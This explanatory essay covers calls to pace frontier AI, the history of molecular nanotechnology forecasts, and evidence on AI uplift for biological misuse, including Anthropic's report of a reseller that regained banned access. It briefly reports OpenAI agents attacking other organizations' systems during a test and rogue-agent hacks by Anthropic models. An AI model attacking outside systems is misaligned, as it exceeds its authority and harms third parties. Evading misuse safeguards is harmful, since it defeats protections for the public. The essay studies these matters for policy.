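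### Pacing, and what Anthropic delayed

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. It gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of other organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both reasons are mainly about losing control of AI, but extra time could also help against misuse by letting developers improve their safeguards and everyone else prepare. After the incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden," according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

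Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

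The November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model, submit to testing by the government or licensed organizations, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, because he thinks AI has great benefits, can be built safely and must not be left to authoritarian states.

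Amodei also announced several delays at Anthropic, affecting different stages of a model's life. The company postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying this was mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights.

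Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones.

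The paused releases address misuse most directly, since they keep a capability from the public until the protection is ready. Better security for the model weights also matters, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards.

### A company judging its own risk

David Karpf, who studies politics and the media at George Washington University, objects that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned. In September, Karpf observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers, but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The company went ahead with the sale on November 19 and raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The share price rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Share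 prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not regard the six-week delay as a serious sacrifice.

Outsiders also can't easily tell what a company has given up by delaying. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception.

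Amodei's strongest reply is that he wants others to be able to overrule him. Karpf says embedded evaluators would lack the authority of bank supervisors, who are backed by serious government penalties. Amodei's proposed law would supply some of that authority, and he also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects bitter arguments over which models to block. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he would still rather give the government the power to block models than trust companies to weigh risks and benefits in the public interest.

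For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves. The US order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary review before release, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee.

### Caution under competition

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development. The signers said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

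Companies have nevertheless slowed down at times, so competition has not eliminated caution. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger runs for longer. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its own models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. But these pauses were short and came after public embarrassments. The November delay is somewhat better evidence of caution, because Amodei says no incident prompted it.

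Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy also intensifies the competition it is meant to restrain. Anthropic has to stay near the front to raise other companies' standards, which pushes them to go faster. He thinks this is not worthwhile if even the most careful company's safeguards are inadequate. Whether he is right depends partly on what the other companies would do without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

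Competition also limits what restricted access can achieve. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, several of which publish their models' weights. If that holds, keeping a dangerous capability from the public may give defenders less than a year before a similar model is available without effective safeguards. Defenders can repair a lot of software in a year, but they can't build up a country's supply of vaccines and protective equipment in that time.

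### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, given how close the companies are. Lifland and his colleagues estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay, so engineers can keep improving their methods and apply them when pretraining starts.

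The waiting periods have a larger effect. If AI companies waited 14 days after every advance, Lifland's group expects that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and that of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait delaying it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that the delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland's group gives less support than a result from an independent model would.

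All of these figures are far below the year or two that Amodei said would help. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei wants to slow from 90 kilometers per hour to about 85, when the driver ought to stop.

The estimates are a serious problem for pacing as a way to buy time, but they don't measure everything a delay might achieve. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the next model is delayed by only three days. The value of the paused releases likewise depends on whether the classifiers improve in the meantime. For misuse, what Anthropic finishes before it resumes matters more than how long it waits. Amodei has said he will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with progress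 by January.

### When protection and danger are the same work

Differential technological development requires people to tell protective work from dangerous work, and they often can't. A program that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Research on how a virus might become more contagious may help in designing a vaccine, but it also produces knowledge an attacker would want.

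AI safeguards can also be misused. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment research, observes that the methods developers use to remove dangerous knowledge from a model would work just as well on politically inconvenient knowledge. A government that can require companies to filter out weapons research could use the same power to suppress criticism.

Supporters of differential development have two reasonable replies. First, some protective measures, such as better ventilation, stockpiled masks and monitoring of sewage for new diseases, give attackers almost no help, so governments can fund them without first solving the harder cases. Second, when the same tool helps both attackers and defenders, its developer can still decide who gets it first, as OpenAI did when it gave selected testers Astra's most advanced security functions.

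That second approach suits software much better than biology, where the secret can get out before researchers develop a vaccine and people take it.

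## What became of molecular nanotechnology

Joy, Drexler, Kurzweil and Reynolds disagreed about what to do with molecular nanotechnology, but all four expected it to arrive. It still hasn't after a quarter of a century, which is long enough to check their forecasts and to ask whether the outcome supports any of their policies.

RAFI, a campaign group that soon renamed itself the ETC Group, reported that rich countries' governments were spending over $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology in 2001. The US Patent Office was granting more than 150 nanotechnology patents a year, up from none a decade earlier. By January 2003 the group expected the technology to be worth $1 trillion by 2015, and one of its staff thought whoever controlled it would by then be "the ruling force in the world economy."

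Supporters of molecular manufacturing were at least as confident. In 2003 Peterson told Congress that a serious project would take an estimated 10 to 15 years, which would have put success in 2018 at the latest. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s the technology would provide tools to combat poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. Peterson also expected new weapons, and Drexler thought the technology would be strategically decisive.

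### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The central machine in Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* was the assembler, a programmable device that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond. It could build a product piece by piece, and some assemblers could build more assemblers. The idea's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules.

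Smalley explained in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in September 2001, why self-replication mattered so much. A single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of anything. If it could copy itself every second, there would be a billion billion assemblers after a minute, and together they could make the 30 grams in less than a millisecond. Smalley thought that neither factories of this kind nor runaway replicators would ever exist, for two reasons:

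- Fat fingers. When a bond forms, the neighboring atoms move too, so an assembler would have to control all of them. Smalley imagined a separate finger for each atom. But the fingers are themselves made of atoms, and a space one nanometer across has no room for them all.
- Sticky fingers. Atoms in the finger would bond to the atom it was carrying, so the assembler often could not let go in the right place.

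Drexler and several colleagues replied that the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, already assembles molecules precisely and has neither problem. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published on December 1, 2003, Drexler added that none of his designs used such fingers. An assembler would position a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms hold together on their own.

Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they do it in water, and that life has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he would have to explain a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Computers would control conveyors and positioning devices that brought the right molecules together and kept the wrong ones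 apart, and engineers would choose reactions that worked under those conditions. Smalley thought the list of such reactions would be "very, very short," because pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong product.

Smalley's first argument was the weakest because it was about a machine that Drexler had not proposed. His claim about water was also too strong. Drexler replied that many enzymes had been shown since 1984 to work outside water, according to KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003). The following June, according to a letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said he had heard of no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim.

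But the objection about the short list still stood. Drexler relied on calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems*, and nobody had built a device that reliably carried out a long sequence of these reactions. Refuting an argument that something is impossible doesn't show that it is possible, and the ribosome doesn't settle the matter either. In *What biology does and doesn’t prove about nanotechnology*, the physicist Richard Jones wrote that biology gave a persuasive reason to expect sophisticated nanoscale machines of some kind, but that they might well not take the form most visionaries had in mind.

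Both men also had a stake in how the public saw the field. Smalley worried that frightening stories would make nanotechnology lose public support, and he ended their exchange by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler cited the same dangers as a reason to fund more research.

### The call for a moratorium

The most serious attempt at restraint came from outside the field. In January 2003, ETC Group's *The Big Down* asked governments for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials and a worldwide evaluation of their effects on health, the environment and society. The group was stricter about molecular manufacturing, which it said must not proceed "even in the laboratory" without broad public understanding and assessment. This position was close to Joy's relinquishment, but it was a small part of the campaign. ETC Group's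 *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* notes that only four of the report's 80 pages discussed molecular manufacturing.

Some experts took the group seriously. Peterson called its director, Pat Mooney, sincere and smart, and warned against making fun of him, according to the Taipei Times (2003). Kevin Ausman, who ran a nanotechnology center at Rice, credited ETC with being the first nonscientific group to address the toxicity of nanomaterials. He was less impressed by its warnings about "green goo," engineered organisms that run out of control. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) objected to halting all research and development, but ETC had proposed much less than that.

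In April 2003 Prince Charles raised concerns about nanotechnology, and newspapers reported that he feared gray goo. He denied this in July 2004 in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, writing that he had never used the expression and that such beliefs belonged in science fiction. He was more concerned that only an estimated 5 percent of the European Union's nanotechnology research money went to environmental, social and ethical questions. He also asked who would bear the risks and who would be liable if things went wrong.

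The Independent credits the row with prompting the British government and the Royal Society to set up an inquiry. In their report, published at the end of July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that self-replicating machines would be possible in the foreseeable future, and rejected a moratorium. But they recommended that regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, and that people avoid releasing manufactured nanoparticles into the environment as far as possible until more was known. This was a moderate precaution, since it restricted the release of particles but not research.

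Drexler had changed his emphasis by then. In 1986 he had written that replicating assemblers posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth." In June 2004, when he and Phoenix proposed factories without free replicators, he said that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators but that nobody could build them with the tools of the time. The Prince, the Royal Society and Drexler had now all played down gray goo, the only danger from molecular manufacturing that the public had heard of. Deliberate misuse had never received nearly as much attention.

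### What Congress paid for

President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) two days after the Drexler-Smalley exchange appeared. It authorized nearly $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, including about $25 million, less than 1 percent, for the Environmental Protection Agency.

The law's feasibility study was about self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do when they form ice, rather than being put in place by machines. The law also ordered a study of guidelines for responsible development, which covered the House's safety topics and the release of self-replicating machines into nature. Freitas and Merkle were therefore mistaken if they thought the feasibility study was all that survived from the House's plans.

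The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians believed they were investing in Drexler's vision rather than in products such as stain-free trousers. If so, the promise of molecular manufacturing helped to raise money that mostly went to other things. Drexler complained that interest in more fashionable subjects had diverted resources into short-term projects. He thought these projects were worth doing, but not at the expense of molecular machines.

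Congress had asked whether self-assembly was feasible. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that it certainly was, since manufacturers already used it to make membranes and medical sensors. The committee then chose to consider the harder question of whether anyone could build complex products with molecular precision.

Errors were one difficulty. If a product needs a million steps and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about 63 percent of the products will contain at least one error, so a practical system would need some way to prevent or correct mistakes. The committee was more encouraging about positioning atoms. Scientists placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen positions in a silicon crystal in 2004, and the committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning silicon at that scale. If industry kept halving its smallest features every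 five years, it would reach that scale in about 40 years, or around 2046.

Building large objects cheaply would take far more than that, because the machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict whether they would achieve this. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. This was less than Drexler wanted, but clearly more open-minded than Smalley's position that it would never happen.

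### From weapons to particles

Attention moved from hypothetical weapons to toxicity, largely because researchers could study toxicity in existing materials. Workers might inhale carbon nanotubes, and laboratories could test them on cells and animals. According to the National Academies, the Environmental Protection Agency and its partners awarded 14 grants totaling $5 million in March 2006 for research on the health and environmental effects of manufactured nanomaterials. Some of the concern proved justified in 2014, when the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

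The meaning of the word "nanotechnology" changed too. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* lists the policy issues as commercial-scale manufacturing, American leadership, and environmental, health and safety concerns. Freitas and Merkle had noticed in 2004 that this change was convenient, because if assemblers are impossible, nobody has to consider the weapons they might make, only toxicology.

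Giving priority to particles that people were already breathing was sensible, but it left the question about weapons unanswered. Most people stopped asking that question because they no longer expected molecular nanotechnology to be developed.

### Where atomically precise manufacturing stands

As of December 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or a nanofactory. But scientists have become much better at controlling matter at the molecular scale, by two quite different routes.

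The mechanical route uses the sharp tip of a scanning probe microscope to move or remove individual atoms. Building on the 2004 work, Australian scientists have made experimental quantum computing devices from phosphorus atoms placed in silicon. The technique is useful when a few atoms matter a great deal, but it is far too slow for making things in bulk. A gram of carbon contains about 50 billion trillion atoms, and a single tip placing one atom a second would need more than a quadrillion years to finish.

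Progress has been faster on the biological route. Chemists fold DNA into chosen shapes, and designers use AI to invent proteins that don't exist in nature. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. These methods produce enormous numbers of precise molecules at once, but the products are mostly soft and assemble themselves in water. This looks more like the future Jones expected than like a factory of tiny conveyors. It doesn't rule out such a factory, since Drexler suggested in 2003 that engineers should start with molecular machines in solution and use them to build more capable ones.

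### Was the alarm premature?

In 25 years, no nanoweapon of the kind Joy and ETC feared has appeared, so people who thought they were alarmist were right about the timing. Anyone who had given up useful research in 2001 to prevent an attack with assemblers by 2026 would have lost the benefits of that research without preventing anything.

It is much weaker evidence that the technology is impossible. Suppose that in 2001 someone thought molecular manufacturing had a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and that if it was, a serious effort had a 40 percent chance of producing it within 25 years. If that effort took place and failed, the person should lower the first estimate to about 38 percent. But no large effort took place. If the small amount of research that was done had only a 10 percent chance of success, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

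The alarm also did less harm than its critics feared. Smalley worried about public support for nanotechnology, but Congress approved billions of dollars for it. Drexler's own field was the most likely to have suffered, because scientists seeking money for materials research had a reason to dissociate themselves from it.

### Did funding work as well as a ban?

Advocates of restraint can draw the more hopeful lesson that society left a dangerous technology mostly unexplored without inspectors, treaties or a ban, because governments and companies funded other things. This is a counterexample to the idea that people always build whatever they can imagine.

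The United States never ran the crash program that Drexler and Peterson wanted, and no rival is known to have overtaken it. This also counts against the argument that holding back would amount to unilateral disarmament. A secret project could still exist, but a country with cheap and decisive weapons would probably have shown some sign of them by now.

Still, hardly anyone was restraining themselves. Funders avoided molecular manufacturing mainly because they doubted that it would work or pay off soon, and nobody had to give up a working product, a profitable market or a military advantage. Restraint is harder when a technology works. Because molecular manufacturing never arrived, its history provides almost no evidence about whether people would have held it back, and it doesn't vindicate those who predicted that restraint would fail.

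The third possible lesson is that the question was only postponed. The physics is unsettled, the tools keep improving, and AI that can design proteins may help to design other molecular machines. But no amount of waiting can refute this view, so it would be more useful to say in advance what would count as progress. A machine that built a three-dimensional structure through thousands of controlled reactions with few errors would be a good reason to reopen the debate. A machine that could also make most of its own parts would be a much stronger reason.

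### What carries over to AI

The 2003 law listed "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the societal concerns that nanotechnology might raise, but AI advanced without molecular manufacturing. Many people now use AI and companies earn large revenues from it, so skepticism among funders can't stall it as it stalled assemblers. Anyone who wants to hold back a frontier model has to persuade people to give up something they already value.

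The failure of the nanotechnology forecasts also does not show that warnings about AI are exaggerated. Forecasters can underestimate a technology as well as overestimate it. Brown and Duguid were right to doubt the nanotechnology forecasts, but they underestimated AI.

In the public debate over molecular nanotechnology, one vivid accident, gray goo, came to stand for every danger. When experts dismissed it, deliberate misuse, a less vivid danger, stopped getting attention too. ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) similarly complained that critics were ignoring toxicity while they attacked the idea of gray goo. The same could happen with AI if people treat the weakest story about one danger, such as machines taking over or terrorists misusing AI, as a reason to ignore the others.

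Attention may also drift toward whatever researchers can measure most easily, as it did in nanotechnology when concern shifted from weapons to nanoparticles. With AI, difficulty of measurement is less of an excuse for neglecting catastrophic misuse. Nobody could test an assembler in 2003, but researchers can give people an AI model and measure how much it helps them with parts of a dangerous task.

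## How likely catastrophic misuse is

People who disagree about whether to hold a technology back often disagree first about how likely anyone is to cause a catastrophe with it. A single figure, such as the 50 percent chance Joy once gave for a "civilization changing event," is hard to check, so it helps to ask separately how many people want to cause mass death, what share of them could obtain the means, what share of those would succeed, and how many people a successful attack would kill.

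Suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people want to cause mass death in a given year, that 1 in 10,000 of them could obtain the means, that 1 in 10 of those would succeed, and that each success would kill a million people. Attacks would succeed about once every 125 years and kill an average of 8,000 people a year. Now suppose a technology raises the share who could obtain the means to 1 in 100 and changes nothing else. Attacks would succeed about four times every five years and kill an average of 800,000 people a year, a hundredfold increase with no change in how many people want to cause mass death.

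The risk depends on what share of people who want to kill have the necessary skill, which may be very different from the share in the general population. If 1 in 1,000 people had that skill but only 1 in 100,000 would-be killers did, a technology that merely made would-be killers as capable as everyone else would raise the risk a hundredfold.

Multiplying the four guesses also multiplies their errors. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the result could in principle be wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction, so sensible people can reach very different estimates.

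### Motive without ability

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that the people most able to cause mass death have usually been the least likely to want it. He rejects relinquishment and finds Joy too pessimistic, but agrees with him that most individuals have so far been unable to cause destruction on this scale.

According to Amodei, someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner a virologist's skill by guiding him through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support staff help people repair their computers.

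There is evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei's claim that ability and murderous motives rarely go together. Amodei replies that if an attack requires great ability, the people who succeed will be able ones, even if such people are rare. This is logically correct, but it also means that a list of successful attackers can't confirm his claim. To test it, researchers would need to know how many unskilled people wanted to kill on the same scale but couldn't, and few such people leave a record.

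Amodei thinks the best objection is that people able to carry out a biological attack may not want to. An attack could infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at chosen victims, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people and might take months of patient work. He would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they become widely possible, but he considers this reluctance "very flimsy protection," since motives can change and some terrorists, like the September 11 hijackers, are willing to prepare for a long time. He also observes that mass murderers imitate one another. In the United States, serial killings became less common and mass shootings more common without any new technology to explain the change. If he is right about imitation, few people may want to attempt a biological attack now, but many more might after one succeeds.

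Amodei's argument is weakest on how many people would be willing to carry out such an attack, which he doesn't estimate. School shootings show that some people want to kill a crowd, but wanting to kill millions of strangers, and perhaps one's own family, is surely much rarer. Amodei can reply, as Bostrom did about easily made nuclear weapons, that even a very rare wish is enough. Still, its rarity affects whether an attack happens every few years or every few centuries.

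### What past attackers managed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the best test of what a group with motive, money and scientists could do before AI. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members and hundreds of millions of dollars. Seiichi Endo, who led its biological work, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. (Amodei mistakenly calls Endo the cult's leader; the leader was Shoko Asahara.) The cult tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but its attempted biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve gas sarin killed 14 people and injured many more.

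Despite that effort, the cult killed far fewer people than the September 11 hijackers did with box cutters. But this one failure is limited evidence of how hard the task is, because the cult was secretive, hurried and badly managed. A calmer group might have done better with the same people.

The anthrax letters of 2001 took much more skill and killed even fewer people. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI and the Justice Department held responsible, worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

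If the attribution is right, one person had both the ability and the willingness to kill, but he acquired the ability through his job. Investigators suggested that he may have wanted to revive support for his vaccine work, which would not have required killing as many people as possible. The case is therefore strong evidence of the risk from insiders, but weaker evidence of the risk from people who want to kill millions.

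Al-Qaeda's pursuit of biological weapons is a reason not to assume that terrorists will always prefer simple weapons. After American forces had overrun much of Afghanistan, investigators learned that the group had spent several years seeking the knowledge and means to produce biological agents. Douglas Lovelace recounted this in the foreword to a monograph from the Strategic Studies Institute, a US Army research center that he directed, and complained that the federal government had committed almost $30 billion to the threat within four years with almost no analysis of its size. *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), from the Washington defense think tank CSBA, argued that some people had overstated how easy biological weapons are to acquire and use, and that many terrorist groups might not want mass casualties, but that planners should still assume some group would eventually have both the means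 and the inclination. That assumption is sensible for planning, but it provides no estimate of how soon or how often attacks might occur.

One explanation for these meager results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied several state weapons programs and Aum Shinrikyo for her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She found that even well-funded programs had trouble passing on expertise, and that doing so required stable teams and good management. If so, instructions alone would help an attacker much less than Joy supposed when he wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction."

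AI may weaken this barrier because, unlike a published paper, it can answer questions during the work. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, the most immediate danger is that language models could substitute for know-how that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017, the Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker accepted a $400 bet with Martin Rees on the website Long Bets, with the winnings going to charity. Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. Ridley (2024), in *Wuhan wager*, quotes Rees's reasoning, which repeated his 2003 warning about how many people would soon be able to cause a disaster.

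The joint article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) sets out both men's arguments. Pinker held that very few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe. He added that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance, and that forecasters are rewarded for gloom because pessimists seem responsible and optimists naive. Rees replied that even one successful plot is too many if the damage spreads around the world, and that rare, extreme events dominate the total risk, so years of steady improvement can give false comfort.

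Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. Both men agreed that Rees would win if the virus had come from a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts believed it had passed naturally from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner, but they agreed to wait for better evidence. *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024) reports that they eventually adopted a criterion and deadline from the forecasting site Metaculus, and that Pinker won. He accepted that this did not settle where the virus came from. Ridley, a science writer who favors the laboratory explanation, thinks Rees was the real winner.

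The outcome of the bet between Rees and Pinker is little evidence about deliberate misuse, regardless of who deserved to win. The dispute over Covid's origin is about whether it was an accident or natural, and neither explanation involves an intent to kill. Even an undisputed win for Pinker would have been weak evidence that the risk was low. Someone who gave Rees's prediction a 50 percent chance would have expected it to fail half the time, and someone who gave it 2 percent would have expected it to fail 98 percent of the time, so its failure favors the more optimistic forecaster by only about two to one.

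### Early experiments with AI

Researchers can directly test one part of the problem by measuring uplift, which is how much a tool increases a person's ability to cause harm. They usually give some people the internet and others the internet plus AI, then compare how well the two groups do.

The first experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and got general advice about pandemic agents. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show that the chatbots were more useful than a search engine. In January 2024 the research organization RAND reported on small teams that had spent up to seven weeks planning mock biological attacks. Plans written with the help of language models were not significantly more or less viable than plans written with the internet alone.

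The same month, OpenAI published a larger test with 50 biologists and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. Neither of these two studies found a clear overall advantage from using a model, though Amodei may be right that by the end of 2023 models clearly provided more than Google could for some steps.

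By 2025 AI models were much better at written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, so the company added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

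*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) extended these results to beginners, who did biology tasks on a computer with or without language models. After adjustments, AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. That is somewhat more than a threefold increase; the paper's description of "4.16 times more accurate" is based on a ratio of odds. On several tests, novices with AI came close to human experts or beat them. They did worse than the group without AI only on a test of long written answers about virology, where they scored 0.534 and the other group scored 0.582.

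All of these experiments measured what people could write, choose or calculate. An attacker would also have to do the work by hand.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 the research organization Active Site ran the largest public experiment on laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they were asked to produce was harmless. The researchers gave them a laboratory and a list of supplies but no instructions on how to do the work.

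They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. For growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The group with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

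Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for every task in a project would overstate the combined effect, giving more than a fivefold increase for five tasks, because the same person attempts all of them and someone who is good at one is often good at the others. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was only 1.32.

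The trial's planners had assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial was less informative than they had hoped. At the internet group's actual success rate, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from those models on those novices, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

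The results also suggest that hands-on skill is a bigger barrier to some tasks than to others. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which was expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because the AI models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not spot these errors.

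### Why older results do not settle the matter

Most of the models in the trial were already available when it began in June 2025, and current frontier models are far more capable. A finding that a model gives substantial help generally applies to its successors too, unless they have better safeguards, but a finding that it gives little help may not hold for the next model.

Better AI should reduce some of the obstacles in the trial. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology systems make significantly fewer errors in analyzing sequences and writing protocols. Participants' inexperience with AI may also have held them back. They had only four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. An attacker could have more time and motivation to learn.

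Other obstacles may last longer. More accurate answers do not by themselves give someone steady hands or good laboratory habits. An attacker would also face a harder job than the trial's participants, who were given equipment and materials and could do the tasks separately. High scores on written tests had led people to expect too much. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 27 percent of the group with AI would complete the central tasks, about five times the actual figure. They also overestimated the group without AI, so part of their mistake was about biology.

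Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that the company's evaluations had clearly shown two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For current models, the evidence is no longer certain and the company can't give the same assurance. This is consistent with Amodei's statement that 2025 models might have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in some areas, because the company's concern at that time was mostly about novices, and a model can teach a novice a lot even if it has little to offer an expert.

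### What Anthropic found people doing

The same report is the first detailed public account by an AI company of possible biological misuse on its own platform. Anthropic describes five cases. In one, from May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease that can cause weeks or months of severe pain. Such research could lead to better vaccines and treatments, or to a more dangerous virus. The application described civilian researchers, but they were to do the work at a military research institute, which was one reason Anthropic investigated further.

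ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) emphasized that Anthropic had blocked a request, but the research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the resulting documents. The request had come through a reseller that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the reseller regained access within days. The reseller also used more permissive models from other companies for requests that Claude would refuse.

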